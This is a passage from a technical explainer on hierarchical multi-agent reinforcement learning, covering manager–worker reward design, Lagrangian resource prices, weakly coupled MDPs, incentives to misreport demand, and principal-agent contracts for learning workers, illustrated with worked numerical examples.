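The worker's reward has no term for following the manager's directive. Li and colleagues kept the directive relevant by letting the worker observe only its own joints. It could not observe the walls or the goal, so it depended on the manager's choice of skill for direction.

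### Advantages for teams of workers

Later methods extended HAAR to several workers, at first using advantages based on the team reward. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead calculates them from each worker's own environment reward. In its three-level method, HiMPo, each level receives a different reward:

- The manager's reward for a sub-manager's goal is the average environment reward of that sub-manager's workers while the goal lasts.
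- A sub-manager's reward for a worker's goal is a share of the manager's advantage plus that worker's environment reward.
- A worker's reward is an equal share of its sub-manager's advantage on every step.

With only two levels, the workers receive shares of the manager's advantage directly.

The paper proves an alignment theorem for each level. A policy that maximises its own level's return, while the other levels' policies stay fixed, also maximises a worker's expected environment return. The proofs for the two lower levels use the same cancellation as HAAR's. They assume discount factors close to 1 and goals that do not last too long.

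The theorems are narrower than "alignment with the global task" suggests, because the global objective is a single worker's return. It represents the whole team only under the paper's assumption that all workers are identical and have the same expected return. The two machines are not identical, and an advantage calculated from machine 1's own output would still be higher for drawing 8 units, which produces 48 at machine 1, than for drawing 6, which produces 42.

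Training also updates all the levels at once, a case the theorems do not cover. Suppose the manager and worker both choose A in the one-move game where they score only by choosing differently. Either could gain by switching to B if the other kept A, but if both switch, they still match and gain nothing. The paper defends simultaneous updates by citing earlier experiments that found no loss of performance, but those experiments do not extend the theorems' guarantee to this case.

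### What HiMPo's experiments found

The strongest evidence for HiMPo comes from a foraging game in which a worker's immediate reward conflicts with the team's later success. Ten agents search a grid for food. Agents earn a reward for eating an item. Delivering it to a landmark earns nothing but lengthens the episode, which gives everyone more time to eat. Delivery is risky because the others may keep eating. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of returns over eight runs for three versions of the workers' reward.

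| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
| Advantage plus environment reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Environment reward | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

On the hard map, adding the environment reward to the workers' signal removed nearly all the benefit of the advantage, probably because workers are rewarded immediately for eating, while a delivery benefits everyone later. On the easy map, the mixed reward had the highest average, though its results varied widely, so hiding the environment reward from workers is not always best.

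In a second task, robots explored an area where some places were worth more than others. The choice of reward for the workers made little difference to the final scores. With seven robots, the score was 121 with the advantage alone and 117 with either alternative. Removing the workers' environment rewards from the sub-managers' signal cut the score to 67, even though the manager's advantage would be enough to keep a sub-manager aligned in the idealised theory. The advantage gives the same score to every goal in a group, so the sub-manager probably struggled to tell which workers had done well.

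HiMPo did less well on SMACv2, a set of combat tasks based on the game StarCraft II, where two standard methods without a hierarchy performed best. HiMPo's settings had not been tuned for these tasks, and agents could already observe much of the information the hierarchy would provide. Because the tasks also give every agent the same reward, the manager has to infer each worker's contribution from the team's result. Basing the workers' rewards on the manager's advantage does not remove that difficulty.

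## Budgets and internal prices

A worker rewarded for the whole team's result has to learn how its actions affect every other worker. If workers affect one another only by using up a shared resource, such as power, money or computing time, the manager can express that effect as a price. Each worker then subtracts the price of what it uses from its own reward, and needs no information about what the others are doing.

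### Caps, average limits and prices

A hard cap applies at every step. If a fuse blows whenever the two machines together draw more than 8 units, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8 must always hold. *RCR-Router* (2025), a system for teams of language-model agents, has a learned allocator that caps each agent at, for example, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per round.

An average limit has to hold only over many steps or many runs, so a total draw of 10 units is acceptable if a draw of 6 makes up for it. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Its policy maximises the expected return subject to

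E[total cost] ≤ d,

where the cost is the amount of the resource used and d is the budget. A price sets no limit at all. It charges λ per unit, and total use is whatever the workers choose to buy.

The right form of limit depends on what happens when use exceeds it. A limit on average use can suit an advertising account, which can absorb one expensive day, but not a fuse, which a single large surge can blow. A policy that meets a limit on average comes with no guarantee about how often use will exceed that limit. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) derives a bound on the probability of a violation, which lets a designer choose policies that rarely break the limit.

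### Deriving the price

The manager wants to maximise the machines' total output without exceeding the supply. The standard method is to move the limit into the objective, with a multiplier λ:

L = 10x₁ − x₁²/2 + 6x₂ − x₂²/2 − λ(x₁ + x₂ − 8).

This expression is the Lagrangian. Its terms can be regrouped by machine:

L = (10x₁ − x₁²/2 − λx₁) + (6x₂ − x₂²/2 − λx₂) + 8λ.

Each bracket is one machine's output minus its bill, and depends only on that machine's draw. The machines can therefore maximise their brackets separately. One more unit adds aᵢ − xᵢ to machine i's output and λ to its bill, so the machine draws

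xᵢ = aᵢ − λ.

Total demand is 16 − 2λ, which equals the supply of 8 when λ = 4. At that price, the machines choose 6 and 2 on their own. The manager sends both machines the same price and gets exactly the best split, whereas a deviation penalty left each machine slightly over its target.

The price also measures the value of one more unit of supply. With 9 units instead of 8, the best total rises from 52 to 55.75, a gain of just under 4. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph and sets separate prices for tokens, delay and graph connections. The paper interprets each price as the accuracy that one more unit of that budget would add.

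A manager can also use a price to calculate caps without sending the price to its workers. In *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a language model estimates how the quality of each phase of a job rises with the money spent on it. A search then finds the price at which the phases' demands add up to the budget, and each phase gets its share as a cap. A phase gets nothing if its first dollar would add less than the price.

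On 150 programming tasks, with half the usual spending, this method kept 94.4% of the quality that the same system achieved without a budget, compared with 88.1% when the language model divided the money directly. These figures leave out the cost of estimating the curves, which was about another third of the budget. Splitting the budget in proportion to each phase's usual spending worked nearly as well, but requires measuring those proportions first. On a question-answering task, where the best split was close to even, the method did no better than equal shares. The calculation therefore seems most useful when phases differ a lot in what they need and the budget is large enough to cover the extra cost.

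### Adjusting the price

A manager that does not know a₁ and a₂ can find the price by trial. After each round it applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (demand − supply)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the machines want more than the supply and falls when they want less. It never goes below zero, because a negative price would pay machines to use power they do not need.

Suppose machine 1's bearing wears out, so that a₁ falls from 10 to 4. The best split is now 3 and 5, for a total of 25, and the price that produces it is 1. The table starts from the old price and uses a step size of 0.25.

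| Round | Price | Machine 1 draws | Machine 2 draws | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 19.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 22.94 |
| 4 | 1.375 | 2.625 | 4.625 | 24.11 |

In the first round, the outdated price does worse than the outdated targets of 6 and 2, which produced 16. From the second round on, the price does better, and its distance from 1 halves each round. The manager observes only that demand has fallen below supply, and it never finds out about the bearing.

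With a step size of 1, the price drops from 4 to 0 and then alternates between 2 and 0. The machines demand 10 units at a price of 0 and 6 units at a price of 2. Their demand averages 8, so they meet an average limit of 8 but exceed a hard cap of 8 every other round.

Larger teams need a smaller step size η. With n machines of this kind, each round multiplies the price's distance from its correct value by 1 − nη, so the price settles only if η is below 2/n. A step size of 0.25 works well for two machines, but with ten the price would never settle.

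Other rules respond more directly to the current gap. In *Price-Coordinated Mean Field Games with State Augmentation for Decentralized Battery Charging* (2026), the price rises with the amount by which average charging power exceeds the grid operator's target. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) base the price on both the current and the accumulated excess, a combination engineers use to damp swings like those above. They adjust the price while training a single policy that controls many vehicle chargers, and they apply it to transformer overload instead of to every unit of power.

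In Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' simulation of a district with 600 charging ports, automatically adjusted prices cut overload from 3.59 kWh a day under the existing dispatch rule to 0.0017, and the vehicles received 16% more energy. Fixed prices chosen by hand did about as well there, so the main benefit of automatic adjustment was avoiding a separate search for good prices at each site. They also warn against reading every high price as a sign of scarcity. If no available policy can meet the limit, the price rises to its ceiling and no longer measures what extra capacity would be worth.

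A changing price is another source of non-stationarity for workers that are still learning. One solution is to change it slowly, as Manenti and Iannelli did with their manager's policy. Another is to let workers observe the price during training, so that they learn how to respond to each price and need no retraining when it changes.

### Weakly coupled decision processes

Researchers were dividing shared resources among many decision problems well before they used neural networks for it. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) studied tasks that are each a Markov decision process. The tasks are "weakly coupled", meaning that an action on one has no direct effect on the others but uses resources they might have needed.

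One example is an air campaign with a fixed stock of weapons and a limited number of planes at each step. The method first calculates the expected reward from each target for every number of weapons it might receive. The planner uses these values to divide the stock among the targets, then acts, observes the results and divides what is left. If each weapon has a 25% chance of destroying a target worth 90, the first adds 22.5 to the expected reward, the second 16.9 and the third 12.7. Because each extra weapon on a target adds less, the planner can send each weapon where it adds most, which is equivalent to buying every weapon whose added value exceeds some price.

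The method handles the limit on planes less well. It computes each target's value as if the target could receive many weapons at once, so the plan may rely on attacks that the available planes cannot carry out.

In *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Boutilier and Lu applied a similar approach to advertising. They simulated 1,000 customers with a total budget of 10,000, or 10 per customer, and compared three ways to enforce it.

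| Rule | Value obtained |
|---|---|
| Average limit for each customer | 18,110 |
| Hard cap for each customer | 6,329 |
| Remaining budget divided again at every step | 17,942 |

Hard caps lost almost two thirds of the value because useful spending varied so much between customers. In one run under the average limit, about a third of customers cost more than 10, although the mean was almost exactly 10. But the average limit let total spending exceed the budget in 13 of 30 runs, by as much as 11.7%. Dividing the remaining money at every step kept spending within the budget in all 100 trials, with little loss of value.

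The results were different in a model that Boutilier and Lu built from a real advertiser's records. Hard caps barely reduced the value there, because advertisements had little influence on customers' behavior, while repeated reallocation reduced it by 10–12%. The best form of limit depends on how uneven the worthwhile spending is, which a designer may not know in advance.

Hard limits are less restrictive when many tasks share them, since one task's high demand tends to coincide with another's low demand. For N identical tasks with budgets that apply at every step, *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) proves that a suitable policy can come within a margin proportional to 1/N of the best result.

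### Prices for thousands of learned policies

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses prices to coordinate the learned policies of up to 1,000 simulated power users on a grid. Each user learns in advance a policy that takes the price as an input. Neighbours then exchange their current estimates of the price until they roughly agree, without a central manager to announce it.

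The resulting cost was within 0.2% of what a central controller achieved. When the researchers switched off the exchange between neighbours, the same policies met the grid's limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. An agent on its own could not determine its share of the reduction. The method applies to average limits, so it allows brief surges. It also assumes that one agent's actions never change another's state.

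Finding a price by trial and error takes too long when each trial means simulating hundreds of thousands of policies. In *Ready from Day 1*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Amazon, where a separate policy orders stock for each product but all the policies share the capacity to receive deliveries. They trained one network to predict how much capacity the policies will use at given prices, and another to predict the prices that will keep use within a given plan.

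Both networks observe a summary of the products currently on sale, because a price's effect depends on the product mix. In simulations where the mix changed, this summary reduced capacity violations by 20–51% compared with networks that lacked it. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to coordinate 500,000. Some plans are impossible at any price because earlier orders have committed the capacity, so the manager has to raise the price before the workers place those orders.

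### What workers gain by misreporting

A manager that sets budgets often has to ask workers what they need, and their answers depend on what it charges them. Suppose the manager charges nothing for power and divides the supply according to the values of a₁ and a₂ that the machines report. If machine 2 reports a₂ as 10 instead of its true value of 6, each machine gets 4 units. Machine 2's output rises from 10 to 16, but total output falls from 52 to 48.

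If machines must pay for power, this false report leaves Machine 2 worse off than an honest one. The false report raises apparent demand, so the price that balances supply and demand rises to 6. Machine 2 then pays 24 for power worth 16 to it, a net loss of 8. With an honest report, it would have gained 10 − 8 = 2.

Machine 2 can still gain by understating its demand. If it takes x units, machine 1 must be willing to take the other 8 − x, which requires a price of 10 − (8 − x) = 2 + x. Machine 2's output minus its bill is then

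6x − x²/2 − (2 + x)x = 4x − 3x²/2.

This is highest at x = 4/3, where the price is 10/3 and machine 2 keeps 8/3 instead of 2. Total output drops slightly, to about 51.6.

If both machines understate their demand, each as profitably as it can given the other's report, the price falls to zero. They draw 5 and 3 units, for a total output of 51. The loss of output is still small, but the price has become useless as a guide to investment. It implies that more supply would be worth nothing, when an extra unit would add about 5 at machine 1 or 3 at machine 2. An agent that maximises its net reward while the price responds to its demand can learn this behaviour by trial and error, without any intent to deceive.

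The gain shrinks quickly in a larger team. Suppose n machines respond to price in the same way, and the supply grows with their number so that the honest price stays at 4. A machine that would honestly draw x units can then gain at most

(x²/2)/(n² − 1)

by understating its demand. For machine 2 this is 0.67 with two machines, 0.02 with ten and 0.0002 with a hundred. In a large team, one machine's demand barely moves the price, but it still loses the full value of any power it gives up. This protection disappears if the workers are trained on their combined net reward, because together they are one large buyer and can all benefit from a lower price.

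Some designs avoid dishonest reports by not asking the phases to report their needs. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen have the manager estimate the value of spending with its own model, though those estimates may be wrong. The manager can also pay for outcomes when it can observe results more easily than needs.

### Demands that come in lumps

The price worked for the two machines because their demand changed smoothly. Suppose instead that each machine produces 30 with 6 units of power and nothing with less, and that the supply is still 8. The best plan is to run one machine, but no price will bring that about. Below 5 per unit, both machines profit from running, and demand is 12. Above 5, neither does, and demand is zero. At 5, each earns zero whether it runs or not, so the price doesn't determine which one runs.

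The manager can solve this with a direct order, such as 6 units for machine 1 and none for machine 2. If the limit applies only to average use, running both machines two thirds of the time is better. This uses 8 units on average and produces 40, compared with 30 from one machine running constantly. Boutilier and Lu use the same kind of mixture. Without it, the value of a budget rises in steps, each time the budget becomes large enough to allow another action. Randomising between two plans makes the value rise smoothly, with diminishing returns. It doesn't help when the limit is a fuse that blows the first time both machines run.

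The difference between 40 and 30 is a duality gap, which means that the problem solved using the price is easier than the real one. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) cautions that such gaps can arise in cooperative multi-agent learning generally, and that price updates may then miss the best policy or never converge.

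A price can separate the machines more easily when they are unequal. If machine 1 would produce 42 from its 6 units and machine 2 only 18, any price between 3 and 7 runs machine 1 alone. But because 2 units would be unused, the update rule would keep lowering the price until machine 2 also started and demand jumped to 12. To keep machine 1 running alone, the manager has to accept some unused supply.

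All-or-nothing choices can also lead a single learner to leave part of its budget unused. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a factory with a carbon budget of 31.35. The exact solution has a carbon price of 1.20 and switches at random between clean and dirty energy in one state. A Q-learning agent instead settled on a fixed choice, with a price of about 1.40. Its emissions averaged 28.4, compared with 99.1 without a budget, so it stayed within the budget but left about 9% of it unused.

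### Spending up to the limit, and beyond it

A free budget encourages a worker to use every unit that has any value to it. If machine 1 has a cap of 9 units, it draws all 9, although the last one adds only 1.5 to its output and could be worth more elsewhere. A price of 4 would stop it at 6 units. The incentive is even worse if the manager bases the next budget on how much of this one the worker used, because the worker then benefits from drawing power that has no value. The air-campaign model of Meuleau and colleagues includes a cost for each weapon used, and they note that the best plan may leave some weapons unused even at the last step.

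Advertising systems often treat unspent money as a failure. *AHBid* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner gives each advertising channel a budget and a target cost per click for every half-hour, and a bidder tries to meet them. One of the paper's three measures of success is the share of the budget spent. This measure is reasonable when the money has no other use, but it would reward waste if the advertiser could spend the money better elsewhere.

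In a two-week live test in August 2025, AHBid's return was 13.57% higher than an earlier hierarchical system's. The two systems differed in both planner and bidder, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from better budgets. In separate simulations, Yang and colleagues found that spending and return both fell when the penalty for plans that would break the limits was too strong.

Workers don't always spend what the manager planned. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Cross-channel Bidding* (2024) assumes that they do, which simplifies the planner's calculation but makes it vulnerable to error when they spend more or less. AHBid instead makes a new plan after each stage, based on what the bidder has spent. Replanning corrects for unintended errors, but it can create a new incentive if workers learn to anticipate it.

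Suppose the two machines run for two rounds on a battery holding 16 units. Machine 1 has a budget of 12 and machine 2 a budget of 4. If the budgets are firm, machine 1 does best by drawing 6 units in each round, machine 2 draws 2 in each, and the total output is 104.

If the manager instead divides whatever is left after the first round to maximise output in the second, machine 1 does best by drawing 7.6 units in the first round. It has 4.4 left, and the manager gives it another 0.8 from machine 2's budget because an extra unit of power now adds more output at machine 1. Over both rounds, machine 1's output rises from 84 to 85.6, while total output falls to about 102.1. The transfer itself adds 0.64 to second-round output. The total falls because machine 1 draws too much power in the first round to get the transfer.

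The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. Repeated reallocation did not cause this problem in the advertising simulations because Boutilier and Lu left incentives out of their model. A subagent that can count on getting more tokens whenever it leaves a job half finished would have the same incentive as machine 1.

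Refusing every transfer would stop workers from overspending, but it would also leave a worker short of power when its costs rose for reasons it could not control. Charging for transfers is a compromise. If machine 1 has to pay 4 for each extra unit, which is what that unit was worth to machine 2, it no longer gains by overspending, but it can still buy more power when it really needs it.

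## Contracts for workers with interests of their own

A manager can charge machine 1 for extra power because it can measure how much the machine draws, but it often cannot measure how hard a worker tried. If the worker belongs to another company, the manager also cannot rewrite the worker's reward and can only add payments that depend on results.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the manager as the principal and the worker as the agent. The manager can compensate the worker with money, computing time or anything else that the worker values and the manager would rather keep.

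### Paying for effort the manager cannot observe

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard economic model. The manager first offers a contract that sets a payment for each possible outcome. The worker then chooses an action, which has a cost to the worker and determines the probability of each outcome. The manager observes the outcome but not the action, a condition known as hidden action.

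For a contract to work, the worker must expect to do at least as well by accepting it as by refusing it (participation). The action the manager wants must also be at least as good for the worker, after payments and costs, as any other action (incentive compatibility). The model assumes limited liability, which means payments cannot be negative, so the manager cannot fine the worker for a bad outcome.

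In one state of the paper's main example, effort costs the worker 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the manager, and failure is worth nothing. Without a contract, the worker makes no effort, so the manager's expected payoff is 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16.

Suppose the manager pays b for success and nothing for failure. The worker then expects 0.9b − 0.8 if it makes the effort and 0.1b if it idles. Effort is at least as good when

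0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, which gives b ≥ 1.

The smallest payment that induces effort is therefore 1, assuming a worker indifferent between two options picks the one the manager prefers. The manager nets 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5, and the worker's expected gain, net of effort, is 0.1.

The worker keeps that 0.1 because it could earn as much by idling and succeeding by chance. A fine for failure would remove it. If the manager paid 0.9 for success and charged 0.1 for failure, the worker's expected pay would be 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8, exactly what its effort costs, and the manager would net 0.6. A manager that could observe effort would also net 0.6, by paying 0.8 for it directly. Hidden action and limited liability together therefore cost the manager 0.1. The participation constraint adds no further cost here, because a worker that can idle for free and never pays a fine cannot lose by accepting the contract.

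This cost can prevent work that is worth doing. If success is worth v, effort adds 0.8v to the expected value and costs 0.8, so it is worthwhile whenever v is above 1. But the manager nets 0.9(v − 1) with the contract and 0.1v without it, so it offers the contract only if v is above 1.125. When v is between 1 and 1.125, the effort is worthwhile but the manager won't pay for it.

With more actions and outcomes, the manager can find the cheapest contract that induces each action, then choose the action that leaves it with the most after paying the worker. Finding each contract is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

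### Contracts over many steps

In a longer task, the outcome of each step also determines the next state, so a worker has to consider later contracts as well as the current one. Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the worker's policy is a best response to the manager's contracts and the manager's contract in every state is its best choice from that state onwards. These conditions hold even in states that neither expects to reach, which rules out threats that the manager would not want to carry out.

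The algorithm starts with any set of contracts, such as one that pays nothing. It finds the worker's best response to them, including how the worker would react to any other contract offered in its current state. It then holds that response fixed, finds the manager's best contracts, and repeats the two steps.

For a task with a fixed time limit T, Ivanov and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. At the last step, the worker's reaction depends only on the current contract, so the first round gets the last contracts right. Everything after the second-to-last step is then fixed, so the next round settles the contracts for that step, and so on back to the start. Manenti and Iannelli's proof required a manager that learned slowly, whereas in this one the worker finishes learning before the manager changes anything.

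When a task never ends, the procedure has no last step to start from and can cycle without settling on a contract. In one example, the manager earns 1.5 whenever the worker moves from one state to another. In state 1, effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of moving from 0.1 to 0.9, so the manager offers 1.25 for a move. Once the worker expects that offer every time it is in state 1, it has a reason to stay there, since even an idle worker has a 10% chance of collecting the payment at each step. The manager would now have to offer 1.65 to get it to leave, which is more than the 1.5 a move earns, so the manager withdraws the offer. The worker then no longer has a reason to stay, 1.25 looks like enough again, and the cycle repeats.

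The problem disappears if the manager can observe the worker's actions. It can then pay the worker exactly what the worker would lose by complying, which leaves the worker's prospects unchanged in every state. Starting from no payments, the algorithm finds the equilibrium in one round, with or without a time limit.

### Why small errors matter

In the single-state example, a payment of 1 is just enough to induce effort. At 0.99, the worker idles and the manager's return drops from 0.5 to about 0.06, while at 1.01 the manager still nets 0.49. A manager that is slightly unsure of the worker's costs should therefore pay a little more than it thinks is necessary.

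Ivanov and colleagues call such extra payments nudging. To make effort better than idling by 0.08, the manager has to raise the payment from 1 to 1.1. If effort raised the chance of success by only 0.1 instead of 0.8, the manager would have to add 0.8 to the payment for the same margin, because success would be much weaker evidence of effort. In their general guarantee, the manager's possible loss also grows as the outcomes of different actions become harder to tell apart.

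Nudging was not always necessary in practice. They tested a neural-network version on random decision trees with 1,023 states, where high effort led to the good outcome 90% of the time. The trained manager chose the right action to pay for in about 90% of states. Against a worker that responded perfectly, its return was within about 2% of the best possible, so most of its mistakes were probably in rare or unimportant states.

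During training, however, the manager could use the worker's estimates of each action's value. An outside company has little reason to share these. Ivanov and colleagues suggest training a network to predict good contracts without this information, but did not test it.

### Paying several workers at once

With several workers, a contract that makes cooperation an equilibrium may not be enough to ensure it. Suppose two workers each receive 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives nothing. Paying each worker an extra 1 when both cooperate removes the gain from defecting alone. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a worker that switches to cooperating alone drops from 2 to 0.

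The manager can solve this by also promising 2 to any worker that cooperates alone. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting whatever the other worker does, and the promise adds no payment if both cooperate. Ivanov and colleagues use this stronger standard for their multi-agent experiments because independent learners may settle on a bad equilibrium even when a good one exists.

The main experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their total reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone, but self-interested players take both colours. The manager aimed to maximise the players' total reward while paying them as little as possible.

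During training, the manager found a policy that matched the total reward of fully cooperative players, with payments of just over 30% of that total. New players trained from scratch under the finished payment rule reached a similar total and followed the manager's recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. A simpler rule with the same budget, which paid a constant proportion of the players' rewards, did much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

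The method at first failed on a smaller, 3 by 3 grid. The new players found policies that earned 5–10% more than following the recommendations, and the total was no better than under the simpler rule. Ivanov and colleagues suspected an approximation in their training, which assumed that a player would either follow every recommendation or ignore them all. When they increased the payments by 10% of the players' total reward, the new players reached the best total, while the simpler rule fell short even with the same increase.

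Retraining the players exposed the problem, which had not appeared in the first phase. The manager could observe every move, so these experiments did not test hidden action. They show that learned payments can coordinate two self-interested learners, but not whether such payments still work when the manager sees only results.

### Threatening to withhold later payment

A subgame-perfect manager cannot use a threat that it would be worse off carrying out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a manager that can commit to its payments in advance and so can use such threats.

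In their example, the worker has a preparatory job and then a final one. The preparatory job costs the worker 1/4 and is worth 1 to the manager. The final job is worth 2 if it succeeds. Doing it properly costs 1/2 and always succeeds, while a cheaper method costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time. For a payment p on success, the worker does the final job properly when

p − 1/2 ≥ p/2 − 1/8, which gives p ≥ 3/4.

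The worker keeps 1/4 of that payment after its costs, and the manager nets 5/4. If the contract for the final job cannot depend on what happened earlier, the manager also has to pay 1/4 for the preparatory job. Its total is then 3/4 + 5/4 = 2.

If the manager can commit to its contracts in advance, it can pay nothing for the preparatory job and offer the final contract only if the worker has done that job. The 1/4 that the worker expects to keep from the final job just covers the cost of the preparatory one. The manager's total rises to 9/4 and the worker's falls from 1/4 to zero. The threat works only with commitment, because if the worker skipped the preparation, the manager would do better to offer the final contract anyway and collect its 5/4.

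In the full version of Ivanov and colleagues' example, the worker faces the same job twice, at a cost of 0.8 each time, and the result of the first attempt determines the state in which the second takes place. Without commitment, the manager expects 1 in total and the worker 0.2. If the manager commits to offering no contract after a failure, the worker has more to gain from success, so the first payment can drop from 1 to 0.9. Commitment creates no extra value in this example, since both jobs get done either way. It can even reduce the combined gain when failure is partly due to luck.

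Ivanov and colleagues calculate that this raises the manager's total to 1.04, or about 1.06 if we include the lucky successes of an idle worker, which they leave out. The worker's total drops to 0.1, so their combined total falls from 1.2 to 1.16. It falls because even a hard-working worker fails 10% of the time, and the manager then has to go without effort on the second job.

They prefer contracts without such threats for learning agents, because these agents make mistakes and try bad actions on purpose. This is a good reason for caution during training. After training, an operator could make a threat credible by fixing the payment rule in code. Threats from a manager that keeps learning would be less credible, because its training rewards it for abandoning any threat that would lower its own reward if carried out.

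Using the past also changes how hard the best contracts are to compute. Bollini and colleagues prove that finding or even approximating the best contracts that depend only on the current state and step is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. When contracts can depend on the whole history, the manager can summarize that history in one number, the total gain it has promised the worker from now on, and update it at each step. The manager then doesn't have to keep the full history, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

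Their algorithm uses a grid of possible promises to find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The grid introduces small errors, so the worker may gain up to ε by departing from the recommended actions. The manager corrects this by reducing every payment by a fraction √ε and adding the same fraction of its own reward. Over H steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step, this leaves the manager worse off by at most (H + 1)√ε. With ten steps and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.11. The algorithm assumes that the manager knows the worker's costs and the probability of every outcome, which it has to learn when workers are unfamiliar.

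### Learning what each worker will accept

Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, trained a manager for workers whose skills and preferences it did not know. Each contract names a goal and a bonus for reaching it. A worker adds the bonus to its own preference for that goal and pursues whichever goal has the highest total. It ignores its chances of success, so it may accept a goal it cannot reach. The manager then loses the worker's time but pays no bonus, because it pays only for completed goals.

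The manager records how often each worker has finished each goal for each bonus. It also learns to predict the worker's next action, which helps it infer what the worker is trying to do. To find out what a worker can do, the manager sometimes assigns it a random goal for an entire episode, so that the worker has time to finish. Ahilan and Dayan's speaker similarly had to hold each message for several steps.

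In one task, four workers collected resources. The manager received 3 for each item collected under a contract and could offer a bonus of 1 or 2. In another, eight workers gathered materials and crafted items. The manager received 10 for a finished top-level item but nothing for the materials or parts, so it had to pay for several steps before it earned anything. Shu and Tian gave it loans early in training so that these payments would not stop it from exploring.

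Over five runs per task, the manager did about as well as one that knew every worker's skills and preferences. It also adapted when the researchers replaced 75% of the team every 2,000 episodes. Contracts the manager could change at every step were better for collecting resources, while crafting needed longer commitments.

Most of the workers followed fixed rules. In a separate test with 40 workers, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single goal, the manager learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. These workers did not learn to bargain either. A worker willing to collect its favourite resource for a bonus of 1 could double its bonus by turning down every offer of 1, because the manager's records would then show that only a bonus of 2 worked. The same incentive led machine 2 to understate its demand for power, and the experiments do not test whether the manager could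 resist this tactic.

In LIO, a method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents can reward each other without a separate manager. Each agent learns what to give by calculating how a reward would change the recipient's next update, and how that change would affect the giver's own return. In one test, an agent receives 10 for leaving through a door, but only if another agent operates a lever and loses 1 by doing so. If the first agent gives the second between 1 and 10 for operating the lever, both are better off. LIO agents learned this division of labour, and their total reward came close to the maximum.

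Ivanov and colleagues criticise reward-shaping methods for typically assuming control over how every agent trains and for overlooking the cost of the rewards. The first objection applies to LIO, which needs the recipient's policy and learning rule or a good model of them. The second is less fair, because LIO's training objective includes a cost for giving rewards.

### A tax planner and its taxpayers

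*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trained a manager to set income taxes for a simulated economy. The workers gather materials, trade and build houses, and each maximises its benefit from income minus the effort of earning it. At the start of each tax period, the manager sets the rate for each income bracket, and the system later shares the revenue equally among the workers. The manager's reward combines equality with total production. Unlike a contract with limited liability, a tax can take money from the workers, and they cannot refuse it.

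The level that sets taxes and the workers below it learn together, so the workers change how they earn as the taxes change. The learned tax schedule improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over the best alternative tested, which was based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

The workers also learned to reduce their tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. Suppose the tax takes 50% of the first 10 coins earned in a period and 10% of anything above that. A worker that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, but one that earns all 20 in a single period pays only 6. This works only when the rate falls as income rises. When the rate rises with income, workers pay less by spreading their income evenly.

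The learned schedule still did better than the alternatives when workers gamed it. In experiments with people, however, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez formula, though it did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The 16% gain is therefore evidence about these simulated workers and probably not a good forecast for other populations. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the two-level design with language models as both planner and workers, and reports higher welfare than the Saez solution in populations of up to 100. Its workers are also simulated, so it does not show how people would respond.

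### Sharing out a joint output

Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that when workers produce only a joint result and divide all of it among themselves, no sharing rule can make the best level of effort an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that everyone works at the level that is best for the team. At that level, a little more effort from any worker would cost that worker as much as it added to the output. If one worker slacks slightly and output falls by a small amount ε, that worker saves about ε in effort. Its share must therefore fall by at least about ε, or it would gain by slacking. But the sharing rule depends only on total output, which is the same whoever slacked, so every worker's share must fall by at least about ε, for a total of at least about nε with n workers. There is only ε less to share, so the rule is impossible with two or more workers.

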